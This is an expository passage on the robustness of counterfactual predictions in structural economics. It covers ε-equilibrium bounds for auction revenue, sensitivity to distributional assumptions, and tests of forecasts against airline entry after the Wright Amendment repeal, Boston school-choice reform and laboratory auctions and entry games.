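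If identification fails, more than one set of types can pass step 2, and if uniqueness fails, more than one set of new actions can pass step 3. The revelation game then has several equilibria, and the analyst can report the range of outcomes across them.

To allow for mistakes as well, the analyst accepts any ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. Since a loss of zero is always possible under the standard assumptions, the analyst accepts every set of proposals in which no loss exceeds ε. The lowest outcome among these is the pessimistic prediction, and the highest is the optimistic one.

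### Why auction predictions are fragile

In the old first-price auction, a bid of d earns a bidder with value t an average of 2d(t − d), and the best bid earns t²/2. The regret is therefore

t²/2 − 2d(t − d) = (t − 2d)²/2.

If ε is 0.01, t can differ from 2d by up to √0.02 ≈ 0.14, so a bid of 0.30 could come from any value between 0.46 and 0.74. A bid that is off by only 0.07 can produce this 0.14 error, because the analyst doubles the bid to infer the value and so doubles the error too.

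In the new second-price auction, bidding b instead of t matters only if the rival's bid falls between the two. If rivals' bids have a density of 1 there, underbidding costs

∫ (t − x) dx from b to t = (t − b)²/2,

and overbidding by the same amount costs the same. New bids can therefore be another 0.14 away from the inferred values, so the person who bid 0.30 might bid anything from 0.32 to 0.88.

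In the pessimistic case, people were bidding too much under the old rules, so their values are lower than they seem, and they will bid too little under the new rules. The table shows what happens to revenue if every value and every new bid moves in the same direction as far as ε allows, while staying between 0 and 1, so the bounds are at least as wide as the range in the table.

| ε | ε as a share of a bidder's average gain | Largest shift in values, and again in new bids | Second-price revenue |
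|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.0001 | 0.06% | 0.014 | 0.306 to 0.362 |
| 0.001 | 0.6% | 0.045 | 0.252 to 0.423 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 0.141 | 0.123 to 0.609 |

The range is so wide because a bidder's payoff is nearly flat around the best bid. A small bidding error lowers the bidder's payoff in proportion to the square of the error, but changes the seller's revenue in proportion to the error itself. The width of the range therefore grows with the square root of ε, so halving the width requires dividing ε by four.

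Peysakhovich and colleagues found the same fragility in simulations with 1,000 bids. They predicted revenue for second-price auctions with various reserve prices and for first-price auctions with two to five bidders. Even with ε at 0.001, the bounds were much wider than the uncertainty from the limited sample.

They describe an ε of 0.01 as an error of only 4%, taking the winner's average gain to be 0.25. But the winner's value averages 2/3 and the winner pays half of it, so the average gain is 1/3 and the error is 3%. Regret is an average that includes the auctions a bidder loses, so it seems fairer to compare ε with the average gain per bidder, which is 1/6 and makes the error 6%.

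Some new rules make mistakes more expensive. With a reserve of 1/2, a bidder who values the object at 0.60 and stays out gives up 0.10 whenever the rival also stays out, far more than an ε of 0.01 allows. Revenue could then fall to about 0.29, compared with a standard prediction of 0.417, whereas without a reserve it could fall to 0.123. So a seller who worries about bidders' mistakes has an extra reason to set a reserve, even though neither prediction is precise.

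### Computing the bounds

The auction's bounds can be worked out by hand, but finding exact bounds is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every large problem. The problem is NP-hard even with only two data points whose types the analyst already knows. An analyst who could always find the bounds quickly could also quickly find the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff in any two-player game, which is known to be NP-hard.

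For small problems, Peysakhovich and colleagues give optimisation programs that find the exact bounds. For larger ones, they adapt *fictitious play*, a 1951 method in which players repeatedly respond to the average of their opponents' past actions:

1. Start with a random type and new action for each data point.
2. For each data point, calculate the loss from every possible pair of type and new action. Use the recorded actions for the old game, and the history of the other data points' proposed actions for the new one.
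3. Among the pairs with a loss of at most ε, choose the one that gives the worst outcome, or the best outcome for the optimistic prediction.
4. Add these choices to the history and repeat until the average stops changing.

The procedure may cycle forever. If it converges, the result is an ε-equilibrium and a local optimum. In the pessimistic case, this means the analyst couldn't make the outcome worse by changing the proposal for one data point while keeping its loss below ε.

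But changing many data points at once might make it worse. Suppose two players each choose technology A or B in the new game, and each earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the procedure starts with everyone choosing A, switching one data point to B creates a regret of 1, so the procedure never finds the equilibrium in which everyone chooses B. When the procedure converges, the range it reports therefore lies inside the true range. A wide range is good evidence that a prediction is fragile, but a narrow one may only mean that the search missed part of the true range. Running the procedure from many starting points would help but can't rule this out.

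### Reserves, schools and committees

Peysakhovich and colleagues applied the procedure to data from auctions with a reserve of 1/2. The bounds were very wide for lower reserves and narrower for higher ones, as we'd expect, since the data lacked low bids. The types the procedure proposed also depended on the new game. To find the worst case without a reserve, it set all the unseen values to 0, but for a reserve of 0.90 it left them arbitrary because those bidders couldn't affect revenue.

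In the school example, where an analyst can't tell from students' lists whether they are truthful, Peysakhovich and colleagues found that moving from the Boston mechanism to random serial dictatorship could raise truthful reporting by 26% or not at all. The exact equilibrium worked out earlier gives an upper figure of one-third. Predictions for the opposite switch were far more precise, because students reveal their types by reporting truthfully under random serial dictatorship. The direction of a reform can therefore matter as much as the size of the errors the analyst allows.

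Their last experiment had groups of 11 people choose a point between 0 and 1, such as the level of a tax. Each person has an ideal point and loses the square of the distance between it and the group's choice. Everyone reports a number, and the group uses one of three rules:

- The mean rule chooses the average report.
- The median rule chooses the middle report.
- The VCG rule, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, also chooses the average, but each person pays for the loss that their report causes the others.

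Here the researchers didn't predict a new outcome. They asked how far left or right the group's ideal points could be, given the reports.

The mean rule doesn't identify ideal points even when ε is 0. Suppose the other ten reports add up to 5 on average. Someone with an ideal point of t would like to report 11t − 5, which is between 0 and 1 only if t is between 5/11 and 6/11. People with lower ideal points report 0 and people with higher ones report 1, so a report of 0 could come from any ideal point below 5/11.

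Truthful reporting is always optimal under the other two rules, but the loss from a false report differs between them. Under VCG, someone with an ideal point of t who reports r loses (r − t)²/11, whatever t is. Under the median rule, a false report matters only if it changes the median, which is unlikely for someone with an extreme ideal point.

For example, suppose the others' ideal points are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.001. A report of 0.23 could then come from an ideal point as low as 0 under the median rule, but only as low as about 0.13 under VCG. Near the centre, the median rule gives the tighter lower bound. A report of 0.50 could come from an ideal point as low as 0.44 under the median rule and 0.40 under VCG. So even when truth-telling is optimal, the analyst should ask how much a player would lose by lying.

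### How much error to allow

In the conference's published reviews of this work, one referee argued that ε relaxes only the equilibrium assumption and perhaps the specification of payoffs, and asked Peysakhovich and colleagues how an analyst should choose ε. The first point seems right because the revelation game already has several equilibria at ε = 0 if identification or uniqueness fails. The analyst can then report a range without allowing any mistakes, as in the school example.

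The referee also asked for a test in which simulated players make specific errors. The earlier example of the hidden collection cost can serve as a simple test of this kind. With free delivery, people bid 0.10 more in the new auction than the analyst expected. Under the analyst's payoffs, they are overbidding, with a regret of 0.10²/2 = 0.005. An ε of 0.005 gives a revenue range of 0.171 to 0.531, which includes the true revenue of 0.433.

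When payoffs are in dollars, ε is how many dollars a player loses by not choosing the best action, so the analyst can compare it with evidence on real mistakes. In the British electricity market discussed earlier, researchers estimated that imperfect bids cost no large firm more than about 8% of its profit. In the auction, 8% of a bidder's average gain is 0.013. So an ε of 0.01 isn't unreasonably large, even though it makes the revenue prediction almost useless.

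Using a single ε for everyone is also crude, because it restricts bidders with low values much less. Someone who values the object at 0.14 can't expect to gain more than 0.01 from the old auction, so an ε of 0.01 allows them to bid zero. For someone who values it at 1, the same ε is only 2% of the most they can expect to gain.

The referee also asked why the loss is the larger of the two regrets and not, say, an average. Capping their sum at 0.01 instead would let values and new bids each move by 0.10 rather than 0.14, and would shrink the revenue range from 0.123–0.609 to 0.171–0.531. Taking the larger regret makes sense if the mistakes in the two games have separate causes, such as bad habits in the old one and inexperience in the new one.

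**The range of possible types.** Peysakhovich and colleagues report that their results depended heavily on which types they allowed. When they raised the upper limit, the procedure set some values far above 1. This happened because a bid of 0.50 always wins the old auction, so a bidder who values the object at 1, 2 or 100 has no reason to bid more. A bid of 0.495 wins 99% of the time, and someone with a value of nearly 2 would gain only 0.01 by raising it to 0.50.

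This hardly affects predicted revenue in the second-price auction, because the price depends on the lower value. But the prediction of the winner's average value for the object has no upper bound unless the analyst sets one.

The method treats all errors with the same regret as equally possible, but people's mistakes often follow a pattern. The pessimistic prediction assumes that the same people bid too much in one auction and too little in the other. If they instead bid too much in both, the errors can cancel. For example, someone who bids 0.30 might have a value of only 0.46 but still bid 0.60 in the second-price auction, exactly as the standard method predicts. An analyst with good evidence about the direction of mistakes could justify much narrower bounds.

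Systematic errors can also lose bidders more than the method allows. If bidders keep offering half their value after a switch to a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, the seller earns nothing, far below the worst case of 0.29 when ε is 0.01. Someone with a value of 0.90 gives up 0.40 in every auction by bidding this way, so they would probably learn quickly, but the bounds wouldn't describe the first few auctions. Peysakhovich and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes can be systematic and expensive, and suggest adding models from behavioural economics.

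### Varying the distribution of unobserved variables

In the auction, the analyst can recover each value from the corresponding bid. In entry games and dynamic models, the data are usually too coarse for this, so the analyst assumes a distribution, such as a normal or logit, for the unobserved part of profits. Christensen and Connault (2023), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, still require players to choose optimally but examine how much a prediction depends on the assumed distribution.

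Let f* be the density the analyst assumed and f an alternative. One measure of the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = ∫ f(u) log[f(u)/f*(u)] du.

D is 0 if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. For each f with D at most δ, the analyst finds the payoffs that make the model fit the old data, if there are any, and uses them with f to predict the new outcome. The choice of f can therefore change the prediction both directly and by changing the estimated payoffs. The bounds are the smallest and largest predictions.

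Trying every distribution would be impossible, but Christensen and Connault show that the analyst doesn't have to. Let k be the outcome of interest for a given u, such as 1 if a firm enters and 0 if it doesn't. Let g be the list of outcomes the model must match, and P their observed averages. For any fixed payoffs, the highest possible average of k is the minimum, over η > 0 and λ, of

η log E*[e^((k − λ·g)/η)] + ηδ + λ·P,

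where E* is the average under the original distribution. The numbers in λ penalise failing to match the data, and η penalises moving away from f*. This is a convex problem, which a computer can solve reliably, and it has the same number of unknowns however large δ is. The analyst then searches over payoffs, which can be harder. As δ grows, the bounds approach those that assume no particular distribution, provided f* doesn't rule out values of u that matter.

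A 2019 draft by Christensen and Connault applies this to a two-firm entry game with independent normal profits. The model predicts that a tax of 1.5 standard deviations on any firm that is alone in its market would cut the share of medium-sized markets with one firm from 75.0% to 14.3%. Shifting a normal distribution by m standard deviations gives a divergence of m²/2, so a δ of 0.2 is equivalent to a shift of 0.63 standard deviations. At that δ, the share could be anywhere from 0% to about 32%. With no limit on δ, it could be as high as 37.9%. The 14.3% prediction is therefore fragile, but the conclusion that the tax would remove about half of these monopolies or more doesn't depend on the normal distribution.

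The draft also returns to the simulated firm from the section on payoffs. The firm's response to a fixed entry subsidy was identified as long as the analyst knew the distribution of its random gains and losses. With a logit distribution, a subsidy of 0.9 raises the chance of entering under strong demand from 93.6% to 95.0%. If the distribution is unknown, the chance with the subsidy could be anything from 93.6% to 100%. The analyst can still say that the subsidy won't discourage entry, but not whether it will have any effect.

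Predictions about percentage subsidies are even more sensitive to small departures from the assumptions. In a later version, Christensen and Connault revisit John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines and predict the benefit of a 10% cut in maintenance costs. The usual logit assumption gives a benefit of about 73 in the model's units. With a δ of only 0.01, the benefit ranges from 44.6 to 105.4, although the distributions at both ends look almost identical to the original when plotted. The estimated maintenance cost falls from 2.29 to 1.40 at the lower end and rises to 3.31 at the upper end, so a 10% cut is a different amount of money in each case.

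As with ε in the auction, the bounds initially widen with the square root of δ, so a seemingly negligible departure can matter a lot. Unlike ε, δ doesn't depend on the units of payoffs, which makes it easier to compare between studies but harder to relate to anything a player would notice. Christensen and Connault suggest plotting the distributions that produce the extreme predictions, and checking how far the old choice probabilities would move if the analyst kept the new payoffs but went back to the original distribution. In the bus example with a δ of 0.01, those probabilities move by at most 1.4 percentage points.

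Adding assumptions about the distribution can make the bounds more useful. Christensen and Connault reanalysed a 2017 study by Pierre-André Chiappori, Bernard Salanié and Yoram Weiss, which found that American women's gains in the marriage market from finishing college had risen from negative to positive over several decades. With a δ of 0.01, the gain could be positive or negative for every birth year. But when Christensen and Connault also required the distribution of tastes to stay the same under certain relabellings of potential spouses' education levels, they still found evidence of an increase at that δ. Gualdani and Sinha (2023), in *Partial Identification in Matching Models for the Marriage Market*, likewise conclude that many findings in this literature come mainly from the logit assumption.

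## Predictions checked against known outcomes

Analysts can sometimes check a counterfactual prediction against what happened, because somebody adopted the new rules or researchers ran both games in a laboratory. The check tests all the analyst's assumptions together, so a wrong prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one.

Suppose an analyst doubles the bids from the two-bidder first-price auction and predicts that a second-price auction with no reserve will earn 0.333. The seller makes the switch and earns 0.433. Any of these could be the reason:

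- The payoffs were wrong. Winners of the old auction had to spend 0.10 on collecting the object, and the new auction includes free delivery.
- Bidders aren't in equilibrium. They misunderstand the new rules and bid 0.10 more than their values.
- The type distribution changed. The new format attracted people whose values are 0.10 higher.

The bids are identical in all three cases, so even a complete record of the new auction can't show which one occurred. The seller would still like to know, because bidders who overpay will probably learn to stop, while free delivery will go on raising bids. The date of the check matters for the same reason. In the advertising auctions discussed earlier, a prediction could match the outcome after one week but not after three months, or the reverse.

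A correct prediction can also mislead. In the earlier drilling-rights example, an analyst who wrongly assumes private values still predicts revenue correctly when there is no reserve price. That success might encourage the analyst to recommend a reserve of 1/2, but at that reserve the same mistake makes the revenue prediction about a third too high.

Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, mention an objection to such checks. A counterfactual prediction describes what would happen if only the rules changed, but in practice other things change too. They reply that comparing predictions with outcomes is still the only objective evidence of how well predictions serve policy decisions. This seems right, since whoever adopts a reform also faces the other changes.

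### Flights from Dallas Love Field

In 1979 the United States introduced the Wright Amendment, a law meant to encourage airlines to use the newer Dallas Fort Worth airport. By the early 2000s, it allowed flights from the more central Dallas Love Field only to places in Texas and some neighbouring states. Full repeal took effect in 2014.

Ciliberto and Tamer had published a prediction five years earlier. The amendment restricted 81 of the airport pairs in their 2001 data. Their entry model included a variable for this restriction, which they set to zero before solving the model again. Because the model had several equilibria, they reported the largest increase in entry it allowed for each airline.

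Canen and Song later applied their own method, which relies on the invariance condition, to the same data. They regressed each airline's entry on the characteristics of the route and of all four airlines, then set the restriction to zero. They used both a linear regression and a more flexible one, which averages entry over similar routes. They also collected 2015 data on the same 81 markets. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of these markets each airline served.

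| | Linear regression | Flexible regression | Ciliberto and Tamer's maximum | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | −3.0 | 12.8 | 46.3 | −4 |
| Delta | −2.3 | 17.4 | 49.9 | 46 |
| Southwest | 50.8 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 47.1 |
| United | −0.9 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 0 |

Both regressions were within 4 points for Southwest, but they missed Delta by 48 and 29 points. The flexible regression also missed American by 17 points, although it has the better theoretical justification, since equilibrium entry isn't generally linear in market characteristics. The standard errors for Delta and American are all about 4 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain these misses. For the three airlines other than Southwest, the linear regression was off by an average of 17 points, as predicting no change would have been.

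No airline exceeded Ciliberto and Tamer's maximum, and their model allowed for Delta's expansion when the regressions didn't. But an upper limit of 46 points for American is a weak test, because the prediction would have held whether American entered none of the markets or nearly half of them. Canen and Song fairly describe that range as wide for policy analysis.

It isn't clear which assumption failed for Delta:

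- Delta had changed. It completed its purchase of another airline, Northwest, in 2010, so its costs and network in 2015 may have differed from those in the old data.
- The firms may have changed equilibrium. Canen and Song note that the pattern, with Southwest and Delta entering and the other two staying out, is consistent with a game that has several equilibria.
- The rules changed in another way. The agreement behind the repeal also reduced the number of gates at Love Field, which the predictions ignored.
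- The model may have misdescribed the decision. From Love Field, Delta flew only to Atlanta, but the data count journeys with a stop as separate markets.

An increase of 46 percentage points across 81 markets is about 37 markets, and Delta could have entered most of them through a single decision to fly to Atlanta. The model treats unobserved profits as independent across markets, as if Delta had made 81 separate decisions. If they aren't independent, the standard errors are too small, and the check provides much less evidence than 81 independent markets would, both for the predictions that succeeded and for those that failed.

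The actual changes also include the effects of everything else that happened on these routes between 2001 and 2015. There is no comparison group, so some of the accuracy for Southwest may be luck. Canen and Song used only old data to make their predictions, but they made them after the repeal. An analyst who could already know the outcome may favour modelling choices that fit it, even unintentionally.

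### School choice in Boston

Pathak and Shi avoided this last problem by publishing their forecasts in advance. In 2013, Boston officials were considering several plans to change which public schools a family could apply to, and asked the two to forecast the effects. The city adopted a new plan for 2014. Pathak and Shi set out their models and forecasts in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014) before the new applications were available.

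Under the old plan, families could rank any school in their third of the city or within a mile of home. The new plan gave each family its own list, based on its address and the schools' test results. For the average applicant to the earlier of the two main entry grades, the reform removed sixteen options, added three and kept nine.

Boston assigned places by deferred acceptance both before and after the reform, so families had no reason to misreport their preferences and didn't need correct beliefs about each other. The check therefore does little to test the equilibrium assumption, and mainly tests whether the analyst estimated families' preferences correctly and whether those preferences stayed the same.

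Pathak and Shi compared three models of how families rank schools:

- In a logit model, a school's appeal depends on such things as distance, test scores and whether the child has a sibling there, plus a random taste.
- A mixed logit model also lets families differ in how much they care about some of these features. The researchers specified it in advance, but it took too long to estimate for its forecasts to appear before the reform.
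- A simple rule puts the child's current school first, then a sibling's school. After that, families prefer schools in a higher test-score tier, and the nearest school within each tier. (Pupils learning English put suitable programmes ahead of the tiers.) This rule requires no estimation.

For each of 14 neighbourhoods, the researchers used each model to forecast how far children would travel, their chances of getting into a top-tier school, and how many would be left without a place. In one of the two grades, the simple rule did as well as the estimated models.

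To make these forecasts, Pathak and Shi also had to predict who would apply, which they did from the previous four years of applications. When they later replaced the predicted applicants with the actual ones but kept the preferences estimated before the reform, the logit models consistently beat the simple rule. Re-estimating preferences from the new applications didn't significantly improve the models' accuracy.

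A forecast can be wrong because the analyst mispredicted the applicants, even if the preference model is perfect. Suppose a neighbourhood has 180 places. An analyst who expects 200 applicants will predict that 20 children are left without a place. If 220 apply, 40 are left without one, which is twice the forecast.

Assuming that the type distribution stays the same here means assuming that neither the preferences of each kind of family nor the number of each kind that apply will change. The evidence supports the assumption about preferences. The assumption about applicant numbers caused most of the prediction error, and refining the preference model would not have revealed this. The mixed logit model, which is much harder to estimate, made little difference.

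Before the reform, Pathak and Shi had also tried their method on a year in which families' options didn't change, using data from 2012 to predict 2013. A 95% prediction interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time, but the logit models' intervals did so only about 70% of the time, and the simple rule's intervals less than 40%. Analysts can run this kind of trial before any reform. If a method already makes large errors when the rules stay the same, analysts shouldn't attribute all of its later errors to the change of rules.

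### Auctions with known values

Field data don't show what an object was worth to each bidder, but in the laboratory the experimenter assigns those values, so researchers can check the step from bids to values on its own. Bajari and Hortaçsu (2003) did this in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, using bids from first-price auctions that Douglas Dyer, John Kagel and Dan Levin had run in the 1980s.

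People in such experiments usually bid more than risk-neutral equilibrium predicts, so the standard formula can overestimate their values. Bajari and Hortaçsu tried four models of the bidders:

1. They are risk-neutral and in equilibrium, as in the formula of Guerre and colleagues.
2. They are in equilibrium but dislike risk, some more than others.
3. They are still learning, and each best responds to the bids they have seen so far.
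4. They make random errors, with costly errors less likely than cheap ones. This is called quantal response equilibrium.

The 2003 version of the study found that the first model recovered the values quite well after a small change. The standard formula pools everyone's bids to work out the chance of winning. The modified one uses each rival's own bids, so that the value behind bidder i's bid of b is

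v = b + 1/Σ[gⱼ(b)/Gⱼ(b)],

where the sum runs over i's rivals and Gⱼ and gⱼ are the distribution and density of rival j's bids.

For example, suppose Alice's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.50, while Bob's tend to be higher, falling below b with probability 4b². If Alice bids 0.30, her value must be 0.45, because a slightly higher bid would noticeably improve her chances against Bob. If Bob bids 0.30, his value must be 0.60. An analyst who pools their bids would infer a value of 0.52 for both.

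It isn't obvious why bidders in the experiment should differ in this way. Bajari and Hortaçsu suggest that some people may have enjoyed winning for its own sake, and say they discovered the improvement by accident. Accurate estimates therefore don't prove that the assumptions behind them are true. If researchers choose a modification because it brings estimates closer to the known values, they also need to test it on new data.

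The journal version (Bajari and Hortaçsu, 2005) instead concluded that the risk-averse model gave reasonable estimates. Both versions favour a model in which bidders are in equilibrium, which is some support for using equilibrium to recover values. But they differ on bidders' attitudes to risk, and in an earlier example that assumption changed predicted second-price revenue by a quarter.

### Entry games in the laboratory

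Salz and Vespa (2020), in *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, checked the whole method, from estimating payoffs to predicting play in a new game. They had students play an entry game and estimated its payoffs from the students' decisions, as if the payoffs were unknown. They then predicted play under different payoffs and compared their predictions with how other students played that version.

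Two firms start in the market. In each round, a firm alone in the market earns 2A. If both are in, each chooses low or high output. They earn A each if both choose low and 2A − B each if both choose high. A firm can then leave and collect a random scrap value between 0 and 1. A firm that is out can enter by paying C plus a random amount between 0 and 1. B was always 0.60 and C was 0.15, while A was 0.05, 0.25 or 0.40.

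The analyst sees only who enters and leaves, and assumes a *Markov-perfect equilibrium*, in which players respond to the current situation but not to how they reached it. The game has one symmetric Markov-perfect equilibrium, with high output whenever both players are in the market. But players can also collude, each keeping output low for as long as the other does. This can be an equilibrium when A is 0.05 or 0.25, but not when A is 0.40, because a player then gains too much by raising output. An analyst who uses data from the game with A at 0.40 to predict play at 0.05 or 0.25 could therefore be assuming the wrong equilibrium.

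To find out how much this mattered, Salz and Vespa also ran each game without the output choice, paying both firms 2A − B whenever both were in the market. Players can't collude on output in this version, so any errors must have another cause. The table shows the average error in the predicted value of a firm.

| Data from the game with | Prediction for the game with | Error when players can collude | Error when they can't |
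|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.40 | A = 0.25 | 38% | 41% |
| A = 0.40 | A = 0.05 | 69% | 65% |
| A = 0.25 | A = 0.40 | 82% | 84% |
| A = 0.25 | A = 0.05 | 65% | 51% |
| A = 0.05 | A = 0.40 | 949% | 716% |
| A = 0.05 | A = 0.25 | 622% | 326% |

The errors are large even when players can't collude. When collusion could be an equilibrium, about half of the players tried it in the first round, but only about a quarter had a partner who did the same, and most agreements soon broke down. In a separate calculation, the researchers carried over from the old game only the estimate of B, the one that collusion distorts. Collusion then added at most 15 percentage points to the error, and never more than a third of what full collusion could have added.

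The bigger problem was what Salz and Vespa call inertia: players stayed where they were more often than equilibrium predicts. With A at 0.05 and no output choice, a firm alone in the market stayed 71% of the time instead of 46%. With A at 0.40, a firm facing an empty market entered 44% of the time instead of 68%. The analyst, who assumes that players optimise, concludes that entry must be expensive. These are the estimates for the middle game:

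| | True value | Estimate when players can collude | Estimate when they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (half of what a firm earns alone) | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| B (loss from a rival's high output) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| C (fixed part of the entry cost) | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The very large errors in the last two rows of the earlier table arise partly because the analyst has to scale up a small mistake. When A is 0.05 and there is no output choice, the analyst estimates A at 0.08. The analyst knows that A will be eight times as large in the new game, and so predicts play with A at 0.64 instead of 0.40. At 0.64, the model predicts that a firm in the market will never leave.

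More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the players' mistakes mostly go in one direction. Adding to the model a cost that players seem to feel whenever they enter or leave brought the estimates of B and C closer to their true values and often reduced the prediction errors. The unmodified model predicted the direction of differences much better than their size. Salz and Vespa made 60 comparisons between situations and games, such as whether firms are more likely to enter an empty market than an occupied one, and every difference had the predicted sign.

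Collusion did little harm in the experiment, but the players couldn't talk to each other, so this finding may not apply to industries where firms can. The experiment also doesn't test selection among several Markov-perfect equilibria, because its design deliberately leaves only one symmetric equilibrium.

### Few tests, mostly of small changes

As far as Pathak and Shi know, theirs is the first study since the 1970s to publish a choice model's predictions before a reform and then check them. In the earlier study, Daniel McFadden and colleagues forecast how many people would use San Francisco's new rapid transit system. Pathak and Shi also list a few checks that researchers made afterwards, with mixed results. Peters found in 2006 that simulations of airline mergers didn't accurately predict ticket prices, while Misra and Nair reported in 2011 that a pay scheme they had designed with a model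 performed as the model predicted.

The two field reforms described above also made fairly modest changes to the game. Most air routes had never been subject to the Wright Amendment, so the old data already showed how airlines behave without it. In Boston, about four-fifths of the options on an average new list had been on the old one, and the assignment procedure stayed the same. An analyst most needs an equilibrium model for larger changes, such as a switch from first-price to second-price auctions or from the Boston mechanism to random serial dictatorship, because old behaviour is a poor guide to play under the new rules.

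The reforms governments adopt aren't a random sample of those analysts make predictions about. Suppose two plans would each leave 100 children without a place, and the forecast for each is equally likely to be 80 or 120. A city that picks the plan with the lower forecast will expect 90 on average and get 100. Outcomes will tend to be worse than forecast for the plans that are adopted, even though the forecasts for all the plans were right on average. Nobody can compare the forecasts for the rejected plans with what would have happened.
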